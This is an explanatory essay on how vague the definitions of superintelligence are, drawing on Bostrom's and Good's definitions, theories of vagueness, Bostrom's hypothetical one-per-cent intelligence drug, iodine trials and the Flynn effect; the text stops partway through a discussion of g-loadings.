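# When does a general gain in intelligence become superintelligence?

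## What superintelligence means and where the definition is vague

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers now usually quote this definition. Most of them have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but Bostrom's wording could also apply to people. Suppose everyone became a little smarter at everything, including doing arithmetic, following contracts, reading faces and remembering names. Would that be superintelligence? If not, how much smarter would they have to be?

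The word "greatly" in Bostrom's definition seems to exclude a small advance over humans, but the definition leaves unclear how large an advance is enough and whom to compare people with once all humans have changed. Both ambiguities predate his book.

### The definitions, 1965 to 2014

In a lecture on the dangers of AI, Wilks (2019) traces the idea back at least to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Turing didn't specify how much more intelligently, so even a machine slightly more intelligent than us would have fit his warning.

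In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Turing's, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The first one would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", as quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Good's definition is broader than this argument needs, because a machine far better than people at designing machines could start the same process even if it were hopeless at poetry.

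In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) replaced "machine" with "intellect" and defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He left open what the intellect is made of, so it could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. In a *FAQ* (1998) posted to a mailing list the same year, he gave almost the same definition and also listed "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry". In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) kept the best human brains as the standard and widened the range to "every significant cognitive domain".

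In 2014, Bostrom changed the comparison from the best human brains to "humans". Under the new definition, an intellect is a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", the version quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026). He called this definition tentative, and thirty pages later he wrote that superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", which he described as "still quite vague". He probably did not intend a change of meaning, but a person of middling ability who gained a good deal of intelligence might qualify under the first wording and not the second.

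All of these definitions have a baseline (whom the intellect is compared with), a margin (how far above the baseline it must be) and a breadth (the range of tasks over which the margin must hold).

| Definition | Margin | Breadth | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass" | all intellectual activities | any man, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "much smarter" | practically every field | the best human brains |
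| Bostrom, 2009 | "vastly outperforms" | every significant cognitive domain | the best human brains |
| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 2 | "greatly exceeds" | virtually all domains of interest | humans |
| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 3 | "greatly outperform" | many very general cognitive domains | the best current human minds |

Only Good restricted his term to machines. An enhanced human could qualify under any of Bostrom's wordings, and other writers have used the word that way too. The *Superintelligence* page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists genetic engineering and nootropics (drugs meant to improve thinking) as possible routes to superintelligence.

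Bostrom's 2014 book also divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far exceed the performance of any present system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is far better, by a gap that Bostrom likens to the one between people and chimpanzees. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group post on the book, compares the three forms to ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. An older division distinguishes weak superintelligence, which is only faster than a human mind, from strong superintelligence, which also thinks better.

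### Margin, breadth and baseline

Definitions of superintelligence use "far", "much", "vastly" and "greatly" without giving a number. In his 2014 book, Bostrom contrasts "true superintelligence" with "marginal increases in current levels of intelligence", but he does not say when an increase stops being marginal. He suggests a size only for speed, where "much faster" means something like multiple orders of magnitude.

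Putting a number on "greatly exceeds" would be hard without first choosing what to measure. A sprinter who runs two per cent faster than the rest of the field wins nearly every race, and so greatly exceeds the others in races won but not in running time. The same is true of mental work wherever people compete, or wherever solving a problem takes a minimum level of ability. "Cognitive performance" could refer to the ability or to the results, and a small gain in ability might bring a large gain in results.

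The breadth requirement clearly excludes systems that are good at only one thing. Bostrom's example is the chess program Deep Fritz. When a system is far ahead in a single field, he adds the field to the name, as in "engineering superintelligence". The requirement is less clear for a mind far above everyone in nineteen fields out of twenty and ordinary in the last. Whether nineteen fields are "virtually all" of them depends on which one is missing (a weakness at crosswords matters less than a weakness at judging other people) and on how finely one divides them, since mathematics could count as one field or as thirty. Some tasks also have a ceiling. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no mind can greatly exceed a careful human player. Another page on the Alignment Forum therefore accepts "optimal" performance where strongly superhuman performance is impossible.

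The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the difficulty is more fundamental. To give a mind a single score for general intelligence, someone has to list the types of task, decide how much each one counts, and combine the results. One scoring model might give a system 3.56 while another, about as plausible, gives it a quite different score, and no fact favours either. They are criticising the phrase "human-level intelligence", but their argument also applies to anything defined as far above that level.

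This problem applies less to a small gain in everything. Weights matter when a mind is better at some tasks and worse at others. If people improve at every task, they have become more intelligent under every weighting, and the weights can affect only how much. A gain at every task therefore removes most of the difficulty about breadth, but not the difficulties about the margin and the baseline.

The human baseline can mean several things. "Humans" might mean the typical adult or humanity's whole range. "The best human brains in practically every field" might mean the few people who are strongest overall, or the champion of each field, so that a candidate would have to outdo the best physicist at physics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. No human has ever come near meeting this last standard, so it is very demanding even without the requirement to be "much smarter".

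The definition also depends on when the human baseline is set. One person's improvement can be measured against the rest of humanity, but if everyone improves equally, nobody's relative position changes. If the baseline is always whoever is alive at the time, a gain shared equally by the whole species could never make the species superintelligent, however large it was. The word "current" in Bostrom's third chapter prevents this if it means current when he was writing, and for collective superintelligence he states explicitly that the standard is the early twenty-first century. A future population could then count as superintelligent by our standard even if its members considered that level of intelligence ordinary.

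### Vague words

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. For example, a man in Britain is tall at 200 centimetres and not tall at 160, but at 179 competent speakers hesitate, disagree with one another, or answer differently on different days. They are also unsure where the borderline cases begin, so the borderline zone has no sharp edges either.

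Ignorance is a different problem. If nobody has measured a man, people may not know whether he is over 180 centimetres, but the question has an answer and a tape measure will give it. With a borderline case the measuring is already over. Everyone can know that he is 179.2 centimetres and still be unsure whether to call him tall. (Some philosophers do hold that "tall" has an exact boundary which nobody can discover. Theirs is one of several theories of vagueness, and the choice among them matters most for sorites arguments, which move by tiny steps from a clear case to a clear non-case.)

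Ambiguity is also different from vagueness. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and a speaker can clear up the confusion by saying which one they mean. The chosen meaning may still be vague, since nobody can say to the inch how far a river bank extends.

Disputes about superintelligence can involve questions of fact, ambiguity or vagueness. Whether a certain drug improves memory is a question of fact that a trial could settle. Whether a scientific community could ever count as a superintelligence is partly a question of ambiguity. Bostrom excluded such communities in 1998 because they are not intellects and are poor at many things a single person does easily, such as holding a conversation. In 2014 he allowed that a system of many minds could in principle qualify. Two people who disagree about such a system may be using the word in these different senses. Whether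 a gain of known size in known abilities is large enough to count as superintelligence is a question of vagueness, which further measurement will not answer.

A vague word can still be useful. People get by with "tall" because most of the cases they meet are not borderline, and Bostrom deliberately left some vagueness in his definition of speed superintelligence, trusting readers to interpret it sensibly. People can draw an exact line when they need one, as fairgrounds do when they set a minimum height for a ride. Philosophers call an acceptable way of making a vague word exact a precisification. For "tall", applied to British men, 183 centimetres would be one and so would 185, but 150 would misuse the word. Height is an easy case because it runs along a single scale, so making "tall" exact takes only a cut-off and a comparison group (a tall jockey would be short for a basketball player).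 To make "superintelligence" exact, we would also have to choose a scale and decide how broad the intelligence must be.

### What an IQ score measures

IQ seems the obvious scale for intelligence, but it does not measure it the way centimetres measure height, though many people read it that way. Early IQ scores came somewhat closer. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical fifteen-year-old scored 150. This method makes little sense for adults, because their scores on such tests do not keep rising with age, and the main test publishers had dropped it by the 1960s.

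A modern IQ score is a rank among people of the same age in a given country. The test's publisher first gives the test to a representative sample of these people, called the norm group. It converts each number of correct answers into a position within that group, then places the positions on a bell curve with an average of 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. A score of 130, two SDs above the average, is higher than about 98 per cent of the norm group. Roughly one person in 2,300 scores 150 or higher.

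An IQ score of 150 indicates how rare a performance is. It does not mean one and a half times the intelligence of someone who scores 100, just as 30 degrees Celsius is not one and a half times as hot as 20, because neither scale starts from a true zero. Degrees are at least equal in size, but nobody has shown that the step from 100 to 110 in IQ adds as much ability as the step from 140 to 150.

Ranks help with the baseline because they show how far apart the possible standards are. The psychologist Anne Roe studied sixty-four eminent scientists in the early 1950s and found that their median ability was three to four standard deviations above the population norm, or 145 to 160 on an IQ scale where one standard deviation is 15 points. An average person who gained 30 points would score higher than nearly everyone alive but still lower than Roe's typical scientist.

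The IQ scale becomes unreliable at the top. A norm group of 2,000 people will contain, on average, fewer than one person at 150 or above, so the test's publisher has almost nobody to compare a very high scorer with. Even if the publisher could test all eight billion people alive, the bell curve would put the highest scorer at about 195, so a higher score would not correspond to any rank among living people. The tests also don't cover everything the definitions include. Bostrom counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that IQ-style puzzle-solving may go along with wider abilities in humans, but deny that it must do so in anything else. The link might also fail in altered humans, since a treatment could improve puzzle-solving and leave the other abilities unchanged.

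A gain that everyone shares is especially hard to see in IQ scores, because publishers periodically test a new norm group and reset its average to 100. The gain would show up only if people also took the old test and were scored against the old norms. The scale also cannot express a gain of one per cent, because a score shows only how a person ranks against the norm group. A person who goes from 100 to 101 moves from the middle of that group to ahead of about 53 per cent of it.

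## A drug that makes everyone one per cent smarter

*Three Ways to Advance Science* (Bostrom, 2008), a short piece for the podcast of the journal *Nature*, describes a researcher who invents a cheap, completely safe drug that improves every kind of thinking by one per cent. Bostrom used the example to show that a shallow contribution to every field can be worth more than a deep one to a single field, and was not writing about superintelligence. Relativity helps cosmologists but is of little use to geneticists, whereas a drug that improved thinking would help both. Someone who took the drug would hardly notice the difference. But Bostrom estimated that if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, science would speed up by about as much as if 100,000 new scientists had joined them, which is more than even Einstein or Darwin could have contributed.

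The drug is a good first test of the definition because the gain it produces is as broad as superintelligence requires but far too small.

### Is it worth 100,000 scientists?

One per cent of 10 million is 100,000, so the arithmetic is right. But the estimate assumes that making scientists think one per cent better and adding one per cent more scientists would each produce one per cent more science.

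Suppose instead that scientific output is proportional to the quality of scientists' thinking raised to the power *a*, times the number of scientists raised to the power *b*. The drug then multiplies output by 1.01 to the power *a*, and matching that gain would take about *a*/*b* per cent more scientists. Bostrom's figure holds when *a* and *b* are equal. If new scientists often duplicate others' work, *b* is below 1, and at *b* = 0.5 (with *a* still at 1) the drug is equivalent to adding 200,000 scientists. But researchers also spend time waiting for cells to grow and for committees to award grants, and better thinking does not shorten the wait. If waiting takes up half their time, *a* falls to about 0.5 and the figure is 100,000 again. Some problems, though, may be out of reach below a certain level of ability, and a small gain that brought many scientists up to that level could push *a*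 well above 1.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours republished the piece with bolder wording. Its *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012) says the drug is worth "at least" 100,000 scientists and probably much more. That would require *a* to be much larger than *b*. It may be, but showing this takes more than the arithmetic.

It is also unclear what a one per cent gain in "all-round cognitive performance" would be. IQ scores cannot express it because they have no true zero, and nobody has a suitable unit for wisdom or tact. Some tasks, though, can be measured from zero. A person who reads 250 words a minute would read 252.5, and someone with eight hours of mental work would finish about five minutes early.

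Even if Bostrom's figure is right, it describes the combined contribution of 10 million people. Each would add the work of an extra hundredth of a scientist, and none would be noticeably cleverer. A gain in intelligence can therefore matter more to science than Einstein did without making anyone as clever as he was. Whether a whole profession could count as one intellect is a separate question, with its own standard.

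### Iodine

Iodine may be the nearest thing in real life to Bostrom's drug. The body uses this mineral to make thyroid hormones, which the brain needs in order to develop, and adding it to salt is cheap. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, guesses that iodine raises the IQ of mildly to moderately deficient children by about 4 points.

*Iodine supplementation improves cognition in mildly iodine-deficient children* (Gordon et al., 2009) reports a randomised trial in which children who received iodine scored 0.19 standard deviations higher overall than children who received a placebo. That is about 3 IQ points, enough to move a child from the middle of the norm group to ahead of about 58 per cent of it. Nobody can say in general whether 3 points is more or less than one per cent. If the standard deviation of reading speed were a fifth of the average, a gain of 0.19 standard deviations would be nearly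 four per cent, but the percentage would be smaller on a task where people differ less.

More recent reviews are cautious. Cochrane's *What are the effects of iodine supplementation for preventing iodine deficiency disorders* (2026) covers eight trials with 2,528 children and adolescents. It concludes that iodine improves thinking slightly, but the evidence for this comes from only one trial, with 166 participants. The gain may not be broad either. *Diet and the Developing Brain* (2026), a systematic review, lists four studies of deficient adolescents. Three found higher nonverbal IQ after treatment, but none found better working memory, verbal memory or attention, and only one found faster information processing.

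Deficiency before birth can do more harm, though estimates vary widely with its severity. *Interconnected Developmental Trajectories of the Brain, Gut, and Sleep in Early Life* (2026) cites a meta-analysis estimating that continued moderate-to-severe deficiency lowers IQ by about 13.5 points. Keestra, Königs and colleagues (2026), in *Iodine deficiency in the first pregnancy trimester and intelligence in adolescence*, followed 1,211 pairs of mothers and children in the south-west of England. At 15, the children of severely deficient mothers scored 3.3 points lower than those whose mothers had enough iodine. The study was observational, so other differences between the families may explain part of the gap. The researchers also found no link between iodine and overall IQ across the whole range of iodine levels. Where the deficiency is mild, treating pregnant women may not improve their children's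 thinking. *Iodine in Health and Disease* (2026) reports that trials in Sweden, India and Thailand have generally found no such benefit.

Iodine prevents a loss of intelligence, so a child who gets enough develops the abilities she would have had in a place with iodine-rich soil. Those abilities lie within the ordinary human range, and even 13.5 IQ points is less than one standard deviation. Nobody calls a population superintelligent because its salt is iodised. The rise in test scores over the twentieth century was larger and is harder to classify.

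### "Super" as "above"

Someone might still insist that a gain of one per cent is enough, because *super* is Latin for "above". Any intelligence even slightly above human intelligence would then be a superintelligence.

The prefix "super" sometimes covers any surplus, however small, but not always. An aircraft that flies one kilometre per hour faster than sound is supersonic, but a country slightly stronger than its neighbours is not a superpower. What writers have meant by "superintelligence" is better evidence than the prefix, and some early texts seem to support the "any surplus" reading.

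In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a symposium sponsored by NASA that technology would soon create "entities with greater than human intelligence", an event he called the Singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the published version of the talk, lists four ways it might happen, including biologists improving the natural human intellect. "Greater than human" sets no minimum margin, but Vinge's examples all involve enormous gaps. He compares the change to the difference between people and the lower animals, and he imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. He also says that someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If any improvement on unaided humans were enough, the Singularity would have arrived by 1993, but he expected it between 2005 and 2030.

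Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), adopted Vinge's phrase in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which described the Singularity as "simply the creation of greater-than-human intelligence". The institute's own description, which Nova (2004) quoted in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, was about "surpassing the upper limit on intelligence", perhaps by enhancing the human brain. On a literal reading, someone who exceeded that limit by one per cent would meet this description.

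These are definitions of the Singularity, however, and the institute used "superintelligence" for something else. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) defines superintelligence in its glossary as a level of ability "enormously in advance" of the human one, and uses "transhuman" for a smaller lead. Yudkowsky also passes on a suggestion, whose author he could not remember, that "transhuman" should mean three or four times human capacity and "superintelligence" perhaps a hundred or a thousand times. The early texts therefore give some support to the "any surplus" reading of "Singularity", but none to the same reading of "superintelligence".

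Comparing people who took the drug with the human maximum before it existed would do little to qualify them as superintelligent. Most would still be far below that maximum. Only those already within one per cent of it would pass it, and they would be different people in different fields, so nobody would pass it in virtually all domains.

A much larger gain could have the same problem. In the comments on *SRG 4*, a 2014 reading-group post about Bostrom's book, one participant imagines a person three standard deviations above John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his quickness. The participant says even this person could not become an expert in everything, because they would not have time to study it all.

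A looser standard would include too much. If superintelligence only required beating the previous best in a single field, every new record-holder in mental arithmetic would have been a superintelligence. About half of humanity would qualify if it only required beating the average.

### The sorites argument

A stronger argument than the one from etymology supposes that researchers keep inventing new drugs, each of which makes people one per cent smarter than they already are. The gains compound, as interest does. Real drugs probably wouldn't combine so neatly, but the argument depends only on the series of levels. The table shows the cumulative gain, and how long an hour's mental work would take if the whole gain came as speed.

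| Steps of 1% | Performance, compared with no drug | Time for an hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times | 59 minutes 24 seconds |
| 70 | 2 times | 30 minutes |
| 232 | 10 times | 6 minutes |
| 463 | 100 times | 36 seconds |
| 695 | 1,000 times | under 4 seconds |

To keep the baseline fixed, compare everyone with people who have never taken any of the drugs. Let S(*n*) mean "a person who has taken *n* steps is superintelligent". The argument then goes:

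1. Not S(0). A person who has taken no steps is not superintelligent.
2. For every *n*, if not S(*n*), then not S(*n* + 1). One more step of one per cent never turns someone who is not superintelligent into someone who is.
3. Therefore, for every *n*, not S(*n*). Nobody ever becomes superintelligent, however many steps they take.

The first premise is safe. The second looks safe too, because a person would hardly notice a single step. Applying the second premise once gives not S(1), and applying it 695 times gives not S(695). We would then be refusing to call someone superintelligent who is a thousand times better than us at every kind of thinking where that much improvement is possible.

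We can also apply the premise from the top down, because "if not S(*n*), then not S(*n* + 1)" is logically equivalent to "if S(*n* + 1), then S(*n*)". If a person at step 695 is superintelligent, then so is a person at step 694, at step 693, and so on down to step 1, where a person has taken Bostrom's drug once. This is the argument that a gain of one per cent is enough for superintelligence. But applying the premise once more gives S(0), which means that people are superintelligent before they take the drug, so the argument does not distinguish the drug's users from everyone else.

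Three claims therefore conflict: people at step 0 are not superintelligent, people at step 695 are, and no single step makes the difference. Anyone who thinks a thousandfold gain is too small can add more steps, but the conflict will remain. The third claim is the weakest, because we may fail to notice a real difference. Bostrom's calculation for the 10 million scientists relies on such differences adding up.

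But in classical logic, if the second premise is false, then there is a number *n* such that a person at *n* is not superintelligent and a person at *n* + 1 is. It is hard to believe that a word as loose as "superintelligence" has such a sharp boundary, and philosophers disagree about how to respond.

### Four theories of vagueness

In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson accepts the awkward consequence that every vague word has an exact boundary, though we cannot know where it is. Philosophers call this view epistemicism. Perhaps step 187 is the last at which a person is not superintelligent. The boundary depends on how speakers use the word, in ways too complicated to trace, and very slightly different usage would have put it at 186 or 190. Someone who guessed 187 would therefore be right only by luck, and so would not know it. On this view the second premise is false, and it seems true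 because we can never identify the step at which it fails.

The great attraction of epistemicism is that it keeps ordinary logic intact. Its critics ask what could fix the boundary at 187. That is hard to answer even for "tall", which has been applied to millions of actual people, and it seems harder for "superintelligence", a technical word for something that hardly any of its users claim to have met. Williamson can reply that we do not know in detail how use fixes the meaning of any word, and that this ignorance does not show that there is no boundary.

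In "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975), Kit Fine answers that speakers have never settled on one boundary, and that several would fit what they mean. His theory, supervaluationism, counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague terms exact (every "precisification"), false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose, for simplicity, that "superintelligent" has three acceptable precisifications, with cut-offs at twice, ten times and a hundred times human performance. A person at step 1 falls short of all three, so it is false that she is superintelligent. A person at step 695 passes all three, so it is true. A person at step 150 performs at about 4.4 times the human level, which passes only the first cut-off, so it is neither true nor false that she is superintelligent.

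The second premise is false on Fine's theory, because every precisification has a cut-off and so makes one step decisive. "Some step makes the difference" is therefore true, but it is not true of any particular step, because the cut-off falls at different steps on different precisifications. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. The theory does preserve connections between borderline cases. If Ann is at step 150 and Bea is at step 160, it is true that if Ann is superintelligent, so is Bea, even though neither clearly is. A further problem is that it is vague which precisifications are acceptable.

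Other philosophers treat truth as a matter of degree, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Joseph Goguen applied this idea to the sorites in "The Logic of Inexact Concepts" (1969). Suppose that "she is superintelligent" has a truth value of 0 up to step 70 and then gains 0.0025 with each step, reaching 1 at step 470. On one standard rule, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if" sentence falls short of 1 by however much less true its second part is than its first. "If a person at step 200 is not superintelligent, then neither is a person at step 201" therefore has a truth value of 0.9975, which is so close to 1 that we accept it without hesitation. No step in the argument is completely false, but over 400 such steps the small losses can add up to 1, which is enough to lead from a completely true premise to a completely false conclusion.

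This theory matches how the series feels better than the others do. But it needs exact numbers, and nothing in how people use the word makes the truth value 0.4 rather than 0.41 at a given step. In the example, the slope also begins abruptly, just after step 70. The theory has an odd logical consequence too. At step 270, "she is superintelligent" and "she is not superintelligent" are both half true. By the usual rule, a conjunction is as true as its less true part, so "she is and she isn't" is also half true, although it sounds like a contradiction.

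Contextualists look at what happens to speakers as they go through the series. Delia Graff Fara argued in "Shifting Sands" (2000) that when two things are very similar and we are actively comparing them, we treat them as the same for our purposes. A judge who compares a person at step 231 with a person at step 232 will put both on the same side of the line. If she moves on to another pair, the line shifts so that it doesn't fall between those two either. Each instance of the second premise is therefore true when we consider it, but no single context makes them all true, and we wrongly conclude that they are true together.

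This explains well why the premise is so tempting, but it explains less well what happens when the context stays fixed. If a committee marks each of the 696 levels "yes" or "no" by a single standard, it is as hard as before to say where the marks should change, and contextualists need one of the other theories, or something like one, to answer that.

These four theories differ on logic and on whether the boundary is a hidden fact, but the choice between them makes almost no difference to Bostrom's drug. On all four, one can hold that a person at step 0 is not superintelligent and a person at step 695 is, and none of them lets anyone argue that because the person at step 695 is superintelligent, the person at step 0 is too.

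### How much is "greatly"?

The theories of vagueness apply equally well to "tall" or "bald". Bostrom's definition uses the phrase "greatly exceeds", and linguists have studied how such phrases work.

If *f* measures performance, *x* exceeds *y* whenever *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) is above zero, so "exceeds" by itself is not vague in the relevant way. The "any surplus" reading of "superintelligence" leaves out the word "greatly" in its definition. On a common analysis, "greatly" replaces the zero with a larger standard: *x* greatly exceeds *y* when *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) is large compared with other differences of the relevant kind, called the comparison class. The linguist Christopher Kennedy, in "Vagueness and Grammar" (2007), gives a similar account of "tall", on which a tall person is one whose height stands out. A tower 200 metres taller than the one next to it greatly exceeds it in height, but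 a Himalayan mountain 200 metres higher than another does not.

The definition of superintelligence does not specify a comparison class, and two choices seem natural. We could compare the gain with the differences between individual humans, by which standard the gap between an average person and one of the best scientists is already great. Or we could compare it with the differences between species, such as people and chimpanzees, which make the whole human range look narrow. Yudkowsky's glossary uses both, calling a lead like Einstein's over the average person "weak transhumanity" and a lead like that of people over chimpanzees "strong transhumanity". Bostrom also uses chimpanzees as his comparison for quality superintelligence, which suggests that he had the wider class in mind, at least for that form.

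A one per cent gain in intelligence, which a person would hardly notice, is small compared with the differences between people or between species. It might count as great compared with the differences between successive records. A runner who improved the marathon record by one per cent would take more than a minute off it, and athletes would talk about it for years. But this comparison applies only to people who are already at the top of their field, and it measures how remarkable the improvement is for a record. Bostrom's definition concerns how far an intellect exceeds humans in general, over virtually all domains.

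The word "greatly" therefore excludes the drug, but it does not specify how many more steps would be enough. Choosing between the two comparison classes would narrow the range considerably, though either would leave borderline cases. A threshold of ten or fifty times human performance could be a reasonable way to make "greatly" exact, but a threshold of 1.01 times could not, because it would in effect remove the word from the definition.

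## The twentieth-century rise in IQ scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade over much of the twentieth century, in most of the countries psychologists studied. They call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. It came to about 30 points over a hundred years, roughly ten times the gain in the iodine trial, and it affected whole populations. If the scores measured intelligence, the average person in 2000 was far more intelligent than the average person in 1900, but nobody called the people of 2000 superintelligent.

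Publishers keep resetting the average score to 100, which hides the rise. To detect it, some researchers give the same people an old test and a new one. People score lower on the new test because its norm group performed better than the old test's norm group. Other researchers give the same unchanged test to successive generations.

Flynn recounts in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that in November 1984 he received data showing enormous gains among Dutch men in one generation. In 1987 he published a comparison of fourteen nations, with gains of 5 to 25 points in a generation. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had said what evidence would convince him that such gains were real. The test had to stay the same, and the people taking it had to have reached their mental peak, in case the younger generation was merely maturing earlier. The test also had to depend little on culture, like Raven's Progressive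 Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. Jensen thought these puzzles were the purest measure of general intelligence and expected no gain on them. But Dutch conscripts took an unchanged set of them at about 18, and between 1952 and 1982 their scores rose by the equivalent of about 20 IQ points.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples, covering almost 4 million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013. The average gain was 2.8 IQ points a decade, or about two standard deviations over the whole period, but gains varied with the kind of ability.

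| Type of test | What it asks for | Gain per decade (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | reasoning that needs little prior knowledge, such as continuing a number series | 4.1 |
| Spatial | turning objects round in the mind | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | a mixture of several kinds of task | 2.8 |
| Crystallised | knowledge, such as vocabulary or capital cities | 2.1 |

Full-scale scores rose by less than one point a decade before the 1920s, by about seven a decade from then until 1935, and by two or three for most of the time since. Genetic change over these few generations was far too small to explain the rise. Proposed causes include better schooling, better nutrition and less infectious disease, though Pietschnig and Voracek doubt that schooling can explain the large gains in fluid reasoning.

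### A shift of two standard deviations

If the whole bell curve moved up by 30 points and kept its shape, someone with an average score today would have scored 130 on the norms of a century ago, ahead of about 98 per cent of people then. The number of people above a given score would grow by a larger factor the higher the score, because the curve thins out faster towards the top.

| Score on the old norms | People above it per million, then | People above it per million, now | Growth |
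|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 158,700 | 841,300 | 5-fold |
| 130 | 22,750 | 500,000 | 22-fold |
| 145 | 1,350 | 158,700 | 118-fold |
| 160 | 32 | 22,750 | about 700-fold |

In a school of a thousand pupils, about twenty-three would score above 160 on the old norms, a level that only about one person in 32,000 used to reach. By the same arithmetic, the average person of a century ago would score 70 today, about where psychologists start to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability.

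Even taken at face value, these figures would put the average person below Roe's typical scientist, and so well short of the best human brains, Bostrom's 1998 standard. Only the few people at the very top would clearly surpass everyone in the old population. They would lead by about 30 points, which is a borderline case of being "much smarter" than the best brains of 1910.

### The missing geniuses

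Flynn doubted that such figures showed a real rise in intelligence. A gain of 20 points would have multiplied the number of Dutch people with IQs above 150 by more than fifty, and he argued that this should have produced an unmistakable surge in scientific and cultural achievement. He found no report of one, and nobody had remarked on how much brighter schoolchildren had become. He concluded that the tests measured something other than intelligence. Wikipedia's article *Flynn effect* describes it as a minor sort of "abstract problem-solving ability" with little practical significance.

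His argument can be used to test any claimed gain in general intelligence, because a large, real gain should show in what people achieve. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because achievements also grow when there are more people, better tools and more knowledge to build on. Pietschnig and Voracek mention researchers who saw signs of rising intelligence in the falling ages of top chess players, the better results of young bridge players, and the growing numbers of patents and scientific papers. But young chess players now train with computers, and countries employ many more scientists than they used to, so these trends could have appeared without any change in ability.

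Fame is scarce, which would explain why there are not 700 times as many famous scientists even if the geniuses exist. At most three people can share a Nobel Prize in physics, however many deserve it, and newspapers have room for only so many great minds. But Flynn was not looking only for fame. If scores rose three points a decade, a teacher whose career ran from 1940 to 1980 would notice that the average pupil in her last class matched the sixth or seventh best of thirty in her first.

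Discoveries have also become harder to make, because earlier scientists made the easy ones. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If problems get harder as fast as people get cleverer, the rate of discovery will stay flat. This weakens Flynn's argument, but it gives no reason to think that people did get cleverer, because we would also expect output per researcher to fall if ability had stayed the same.

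Tasks that stay equally difficult make a fairer test. School subjects come close, and performance in them has been unimpressive. Scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which American universities use for admissions, declined while IQ scores were rising. But Pietschnig and Voracek point out that the decline may reflect who took the test, since a wider range of students was applying to university by then.

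The most doubtful step in Flynn's argument is probably the assumption that the bell curve kept its shape. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which gains at the lower end of the ability range were nearly twice as large as those at the upper end. The Wikipedia article describes Danish data in which the number of moderately high scores rose but the number of very high scores did not. It also describes a study of Spanish children in which the average score rose by 9.7 points in thirty years, with almost no gain in the top half.

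The number of geniuses grows much less if the spread of scores narrows as the average rises. If the average rises by 30 points and the standard deviation stays at 15, the number of people above 160 on the old scale grows about 700-fold. If the standard deviation shrinks to 10, the number grows about 43-fold, and if it shrinks to 7.5, the number does not grow at all. The spread does not always narrow, however. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, cite an American study of more than 10,000 adolescents in which scores rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. A test with too few hard questions would also hide any gain at the top.

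Flynn later gave the gains more credit. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), he argued that people had learned to look at the world more scientifically, by sorting things into abstract categories and reasoning about hypothetical cases. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child says that both are mammals, which is the answer that earns marks. This kind of abstract thinking is a real skill that helps with science, law and computing, but the child of 1900 was not stupid, and the answer about hunting was also true.

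The missing geniuses are therefore good evidence against a rise of two standard deviations in every mental ability and at every level, but much weaker evidence against a real improvement in the average person's abstract reasoning.

### Was the gain general?

Psychologists can also look for a general gain inside the test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical factor called *g* summarises what the tests have in common. Each test has a *g*-loading, which is how strongly scores on it go together with *g*. In the simplest model, with everything in standard deviations, a person's score on a test is

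score = λ*g* + *s*

where λ is the test's loading and *s* covers luck and whatever is specific to that test. If average *g* rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, the average score rises by λ standard deviations. That is 12 IQ points on a test with a loading of 0.8, but only 6 on a test with a loading of 0.4. So if the Flynn effect is a rise in *g*, the tests with the highest loadings should show the largest gains.

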